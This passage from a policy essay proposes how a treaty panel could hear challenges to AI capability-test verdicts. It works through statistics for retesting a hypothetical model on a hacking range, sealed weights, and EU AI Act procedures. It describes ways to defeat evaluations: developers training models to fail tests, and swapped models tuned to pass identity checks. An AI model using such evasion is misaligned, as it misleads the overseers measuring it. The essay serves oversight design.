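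An accused state could use Veerpalu's strategy against a verdict based on a benchmark score. Suppose a treaty body decides that a model is dangerous if it solves 35% of CTF-Archive. China could accept that GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and ask how the 35% threshold was set. If the treaty names the threshold, the objection comes too late, because the parties have already agreed to that figure. If the evaluator chose it, the evaluator should have to produce its data and reasoning, and Veerpalu's case suggests doing so early. The strategy would not help against a threshold of one completed run on The Last Ones, because that threshold involves no estimated limit.

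### Detroit Edison's secret questions

The union case was about access to a test, and it comes closest to the evaluator's problem with The Last Ones. Detroit Edison, an electricity company, used aptitude tests to fill certain jobs and promised applicants that their scores would stay confidential. VanHofwegen's *Detroit Edison Co. v. National Labor Relations Board* reports that ten employees represented by the union applied for six openings and none passed. The company filled the jobs from outside. The union filed a grievance and asked for the questions, the answer sheets and the scores.

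The company handed over some information about its testing programme but withheld those three things. A judge at the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces US labour law, ordered it to give the tests to a qualified psychologist chosen by the union. The company accepted that part of the order. The Board itself then ordered the company to deliver everything directly to the union, as vLex's *N.L.R.B. v. Detroit Edison Co* records, but restricted how the union could use the material.

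The Supreme Court overturned the Board's order in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979). Justice Potter Stewart's majority held that the Board had gone too far in requiring the company to give the tests and answer sheets directly to the union. The order's restrictions offered little protection, because the union was not a party to the enforcement case and might face no penalty if the questions leaked. The majority also held that the company could refuse to reveal individual scores unless the employees consented.

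Justice Byron White dissented, joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. White would have deferred to the Board, whose job was to balance the interests of unions and employers. The Board had tried to protect the test with its restrictions.

The dissent has a point that applies to AI. A challenger who has to work through an expert may not know what to ask, and may miss a flaw that would be obvious to someone who knows the job. The majority's answer depends on the union having chosen the psychologist, because the union would have had much less reason to trust the result if Detroit Edison had made the choice.

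The ruling settled who could read the questions, but not whether they were a good way to choose employees. If a treaty adopted the same arrangement, someone would still have to decide whether The Last Ones is a fair test.

The court's worry about leaks would also be greater in a dispute between states. A union that broke the rules would at least be subject to American courts. If an expert chosen by China passed the range's layout to Moonshot, the evaluator might never find out, and no court could order Moonshot not to use it.

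### Where the comparison with AI fails

The energy an explosion releases does not depend on who measures it. It can be estimated from seismic waves, crushed cables or chemical analysis of the debris, and the chemical method is accurate to within about 10%. So when two methods gave different results for the same Soviet test, at least one of them was wrong.

Two test scores for an AI model can differ and both be correct. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on GAIA's harder questions with one scaffold and 84% with another. Calibration would not reconcile these scores, because the model did better with the second scaffold. A capability has no single true value if the tools, budget and number of attempts aren't specified.

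For the same reason, an evaluator can't copy the seismologists' bias correction. They could subtract one figure from every reading at the Kazakh site because the rock there affected the signals from all explosions in much the same way. The choice of scaffold made far less difference to GPT-5.5 than to Opus, so a correction worked out on one model could be badly wrong for another.

Averaging results across scaffolds would not work either. Averaging several seismic estimates brings the result closer to the true yield, since some are too high and others too low. But if a model completes a network attack with one scaffold and fails with two others, the average is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the scaffold that worked.

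Veerpalu's case also differs because WADA could improve its limits by testing more athletes who were not taking the hormone. Nobody has scores on the same test from a large group of AI models known to be harmless, which would be needed to calculate where danger begins. The states would have to choose the threshold themselves, and could use statistics only to estimate how reliably a score falls on one side of it.

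Hiding the quantity being measured is also cheaper with AI. The Senate committee considered how the Soviet Union might disguise a 300-kiloton explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the seismic waves. Digging the cavity would have taken years, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and risked discovery throughout. A developer that knows the test can train a model to fail it for a tiny fraction of that cost.

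The aptitude test is a better match in this respect, because a person's score also depends on effort and preparation. But Detroit Edison's applicants wanted to pass, so leaked questions would have raised their scores. An accused state would use leaked questions to lower its model's score.

Unlike the tests in the other cases, an AI test can be repeated as often as needed. An explosion happens once and a blood sample eventually runs out, but K3 can attempt the same range again from the same starting point. If the treaty states the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts, the model's success rate under those conditions is a definite quantity, and both sides can keep measuring it until they agree.

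## Hearing a challenge, step by step

The two sides could keep testing K3 as long as one of them disliked the latest result, so a treaty needs a procedure that ends. No AI treaty appears to contain one. The procedure below combines research on measurement, the older disputes and EU law, and its time limits are only proposals. It assumes that a panel of neutral experts hears the challenge and that a neutral laboratory can run the model.

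| Step | Who has to show what | Time limit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The parties fix the test rules | Nobody yet | Before the first attempt | Both sides |
| 2. The evaluator releases the core facts | Evaluator: a complete record and a result over the threshold | 7 days after the verdict | Evaluator |
| 3. The accused state files all its objections | Accused state: a specific fault and its predicted effect on the score | 21 days | Accused state |
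| 4. The panel decides which objections to test | Accused state: the predicted effect would change the verdict | 7 days | Both sides |
| 5. The laboratory confirms the model and reruns the test | Whoever supplies the model: it is the one originally tested | 21 days | Accused state, with a refund if it wins |
| 6. The panel applies the agreed rule | Evaluator: the corrected result is still over the threshold | 7 days | Both sides |

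The whole challenge takes 63 days. The evaluator has the heavier burden because it makes the accusation and holds the records, as the ski federation did in Veerpalu's case. The accused state can't see the tests, so it has to identify a fault but not prove it. If it refuses to cooperate, the panel could treat the refusal as evidence against it. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation has a similar presumption, and that a treaty could also make the refusal itself a breach.

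### What to settle before testing

The parties first choose an elicitation standard. A panel would struggle to supply one later because, as NIST wrote in January 2026, consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge". They also agree on a range for the inference budget, such as 50 to 100 million tokens per attempt. The accused state then can't object that a budget within that range is too large, and the evaluator can't go above the range.

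The parties should choose the number of attempts using a power analysis, which calculates how often a test of a given size would detect an effect of a given size. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this method for choosing the number of test items. For benchmark scores, the parties also set the guard band. The evaluator then publishes commitments to the tasks, scaffold and plan.

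They must also decide who wins if the retest is inconclusive, which is likely when successes are rare. After the verdict, each side will want the rule that favours it.

### Naming a fault and predicting its effect

The laboratory cannot test an objection such as "the scaffold was unrealistic". China would have to write something more like "the prompt names the mail server, and without that line K3 will finish fewer than 5% of its attempts". The panel can then have the laboratory remove the line and rerun the test with everything else unchanged.

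The prediction also lets the panel reject some objections without a rerun. For example, GLM-5.2 would fall below a 35% threshold on CTF-Archive only if at least 13 of its successes were false, so the panel could dismiss an objection based on only three.

Changing one setting at a time can be unfair when a test has several faults. K3 might stay over the threshold if the laboratory only removes the hint or only reduces the budget, but fall below it if the laboratory does both. If the panel accepts both objections, the final rerun should correct both faults. Separate reruns mainly help to find out which fault mattered more.

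### Confirming that the model is the same

The agencies tested K3 before Moonshot released the weights. If the fingerprints of both sides' weights files match, the two sides now have the same file, but the original success may have come from a different one.

The laboratory could check this by feeding the original transcript into the public weights, as it would to detect a forgery. *API-TAIL* (2026) introduces a method of this kind that calculates how likely the claimed model was to produce a service's recorded replies. The evidence is only statistical, and the paper cites experiments in which different serving software changed a model's output even with the same weights and settings. The laboratory should therefore use the original serving software too.

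A closed model's name, even one that includes a date, is poor evidence of which system is running. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 replies. Each reply had a label that, according to OpenAI, identifies the system configuration behind it. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different labels, and the most common one appeared on only 18.8% of its replies. An outsider can't tell whether a new label reflects new weights or only new hardware or software.

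Outsiders can also compare a model's behaviour before and after a suspected change. Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match the developer's own weights. Their test checks whether two sets of outputs plausibly come from the same source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies it to unofficial resellers of well-known models and warns that passing does not prove that a service is genuine. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who recognises the test prompts can tune a changed model to answer them as the old one did.

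These methods are good at catching accidents and careless substitutions, but a state facing penalties may make a substitution deliberately and carefully. For closed models, the treaty should require the developer to seal a copy of the weights when testing begins, in storage that neither side can open alone. The laboratory would rerun the test on that copy, ideally in a secure enclave. If the accused state can't produce the sealed copy, the original verdict should stand.

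### The K3 challenge, worked through

Suppose China objects that 100 million tokens per attempt was excessive and that K3's one success in ten was luck. The objection about luck would fail under the imagined treaty's wording, "can complete this range unaided", because K3 did complete the range. So suppose the treaty also has a retest rule, under which a challenged verdict stands only if the attempts show, at 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is above 5%.

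K3's original record does not meet this rule, since a model with a success rate of exactly 5% would finish at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time. Three successes in ten would have been enough. The evaluator could therefore defend a verdict against Mythos Preview with its existing record but needs new attempts for K3.

The number of successes required is the smallest c for which

P(at least c successes in n attempts, if the true rate is 5%) ≤ 5%

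In 30 attempts, a model with a 5% success rate has a 6.1% chance of at least four successes and a 1.6% chance of at least five, so the evaluator needs five. The table gives the same calculation for longer retests, with costs at $85 per attempt.

| New attempts | Successes needed | Verdict stands if true rate is 5% | If 10% | If 20% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1.6% | 18% | 74% | $2,550 |
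| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% | Over 99% | $8,500 |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% | Over 99% | $17,000 |

If K3's true rate is 10%, twice the threshold, a 30-attempt retest would overturn the verdict about 82% of the time. China would naturally ask for 30 attempts and the evaluator for 200, so they need to settle the number before either knows whose model is at issue. Cost and time are both weak arguments for the short retest. Going from 30 attempts to 200 adds less than $15,000. If each attempt took 15 hours, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve on Zero Energy, a laboratory with ten copies of the range could finish all 200 in about 13 days.

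Only the new attempts should count. If K3 had failed all ten original attempts, China would have had nothing to challenge, so counting those ten would favour the evaluator. With 40 attempts in total, the rule requires five successes. K3 already has one, so it would need only four more in the 30 new attempts. A model with a 5% success rate would get at least four 6.1% of the time, which is more often than the rule is supposed to allow.

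Suppose the treaty calls for 100 attempts. The laboratory can test both objections in one series by recording how many tokens K3 had used each time it finished. China predicts that K3 will never finish within 50 million tokens. In this invented result, K3 finishes 11 times, 8 of them within 50 million tokens.

Eleven successes are enough to meet the rule, so the luck objection fails. China's prediction about the budget was wrong, but the budget still matters, because eight successes in 100 would not have met the rule. If the parties agreed beforehand to allow up to 100 million tokens, the panel upholds the verdict. If the treaty names only a type of attacker, the panel must decide whether that attacker could afford the attempts. The 100 attempts cost $8,500 and produced 11 successes, or about $770 per success. That would hardly stop anyone able to run a model of K3's size, so the panel upholds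 the verdict in that case too.

The verdict would have been overturned if K3 had succeeded nine times, even though the best estimate of its success rate would be 9%. That ruling would mean the evaluator had not proved its case. To show at the same confidence level that K3's rate is below 5%, China would need K3 to succeed at most once in 100 attempts. Two to nine successes would prove neither side right, so the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof.

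The treaty could avoid much of this argument by stating a count instead of a rate and a confidence level. "At least 10 completions in 100 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, using the agreed scaffold" is the same rule but leaves less to dispute. The drafters should choose the count based on which models they want to catch. A 100-attempt retest has an even chance of catching a model with a true success rate of just under 10%, while a 30-attempt retest has an even chance only when the true rate is about 15%. States worried about a 10% success rate should pay for 200 attempts and require 16 successes.

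### The nearest existing process

The EU already has a procedure that lets developers, but not states, dispute official findings about AI models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission that its model meets the condition. The developer may attach arguments that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them insufficiently substantiated, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model itself, and the developer can then ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the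 decision.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, but they guide enforcement. They put the burden of rebutting the presumption on the developer, who can support its case with benchmark results. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. This burden is the reverse of the one proposed here for treaty verdicts. The EU's choice is easier to defend, because the classification mainly brings duties to assess and reduce risk, while a treaty verdict may bring penalties.

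*Article 92* lets the EU's AI Office test a model, either to investigate systemic risks or because a developer's documents don't settle whether it has complied. The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, published on 21 July 2026, which lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights and to the machines that host it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't learn the tests from the logs. The developer may object that an outside expert lacks independence.

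Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence, and can ask for an extension. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. It can also choose a small number of outside lawyers and technical experts to see the file without redactions, if they promise not to pass anything on. The Commission can withhold a document even from them in exceptional circumstances.

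This is close to the arrangement Detroit Edison accepted, in which a psychologist chosen by the union would read the secret questions. It would suit a treaty well, because experts chosen by China could read the transcript of K3's successful run and tell the panel whether it contained a hint, without giving Moonshot the layout of the range. The hardest part to copy is the penalties for leaks, because the treaty would have to prevent a state from shielding its experts from them.

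The EU rules also have gaps that an accused state would notice. Access to the file does not cover the Commission's internal documents, and the Commission might argue that records of its discarded test runs are internal. The regulation gives the developer no right to have the tests rerun. The Commission investigates, tests and decides the case itself, although Article 101 lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

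No developer appears to have contested an EU capability test so far. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The unit that carries out evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With so few staff, their time would probably limit retests long before the price of tokens did.

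### How each side could abuse the procedure

An accused state can prolong a case by raising its objections one at a time. The earlier disclosure list has 14 items, and if China challenged them one by one at 63 days each, the case would last almost two and a half years. Moonshot, by comparison, introduced K3's successor after about three months. The warning sign is an objection that the state held back even though it relies on facts the evaluator released at the start. The 21-day window for all objections is meant to prevent this. It has an exception for new facts, much like the EU's rule on reassessment. Fees would not deter a government, since a 100-attempt retest costs so little.

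Repeated retests cause a similar problem even if everyone is honest. If K3's true rate is 10%, a verdict has a 55% chance of surviving one 100-attempt retest but only a 17% chance of surviving three in a row. Letting the evaluator keep bringing new cases favors the evaluator instead. Against a model with a true rate of 5%, it would win at least one of 20 such cases about 44% of the time. Each verdict should therefore get one decisive retest, and the evaluator should need new evidence before it accuses the same model again.

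A state may also bring a challenge mainly to learn about the test. One sign is a series of requests that could not change the verdict, and the panel can refuse such requests. A later sign is a successor model that does much worse than its predecessor on the challenged range but about as well on a fresh one. If Moonshot really reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, its scores should fall on both ranges.

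The evaluator's strongest temptation is to hide failed runs. Computing records, gaps in the numbering of runs and the retest may each reveal this. If K3 really succeeded once in 40 attempts, and its true success rate is therefore about 2.5%, its chance of at least ten successes in 100 new attempts is less than 1 in 1,000. The panel should count every unexplained missing run as a failure. If the evaluator refuses to hand over the list of runs, its verdict should lapse until it runs a new series in front of observers.

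The accused state could also submit a changed model for the retest. An unusually large gap between the model's scores on public and secret tasks would suggest a change, but the state might attribute the gap to leaked answers, so the sealed copy is better evidence.

### Restrictions while the challenge is pending

The panel also has to decide what happens to the model during those 63 days. The EU regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

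The argument for doing this under a treaty is that an attack carried out in the meantime can't be undone. Against that, an accuser could use a weak verdict to keep a rival's product off the market. A 63-day ban would have covered most of the time between K3's release and its successor's, and Moonshot would not have recovered the sales it lost by winning the case afterwards.

The strength of both arguments depends on whether the weights are public. A closed model's developer can restrict access within hours and restore it just as quickly. A temporary ban on an open-weight model is most useful before release. Once other people have copies, it would mainly harm the developer's own customers.

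A restriction should therefore be limited to the disputed ability where possible. For example, the developer of a closed model could keep its hacking safeguards on for everyone and suspend access for users with special permission to bypass them. One success in ten, with no obvious help in the transcript, seems enough to justify that. A complete ban should require stronger evidence, such as a record that already meets the retest rule. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would stop an accuser from imposing a ban alone.

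The treaty can also use the restriction to discourage delay. The restriction should lapse if the evaluator misses a deadline and continue if the accused state causes the delay. The accused state might prefer to settle. *Article 93* lets the Commission accept a developer's promise to reduce a systemic risk, make it binding and close the matter. China could similarly offer to have Moonshot keep the disputed ability out of its next release, in return for an end to the case over K3.
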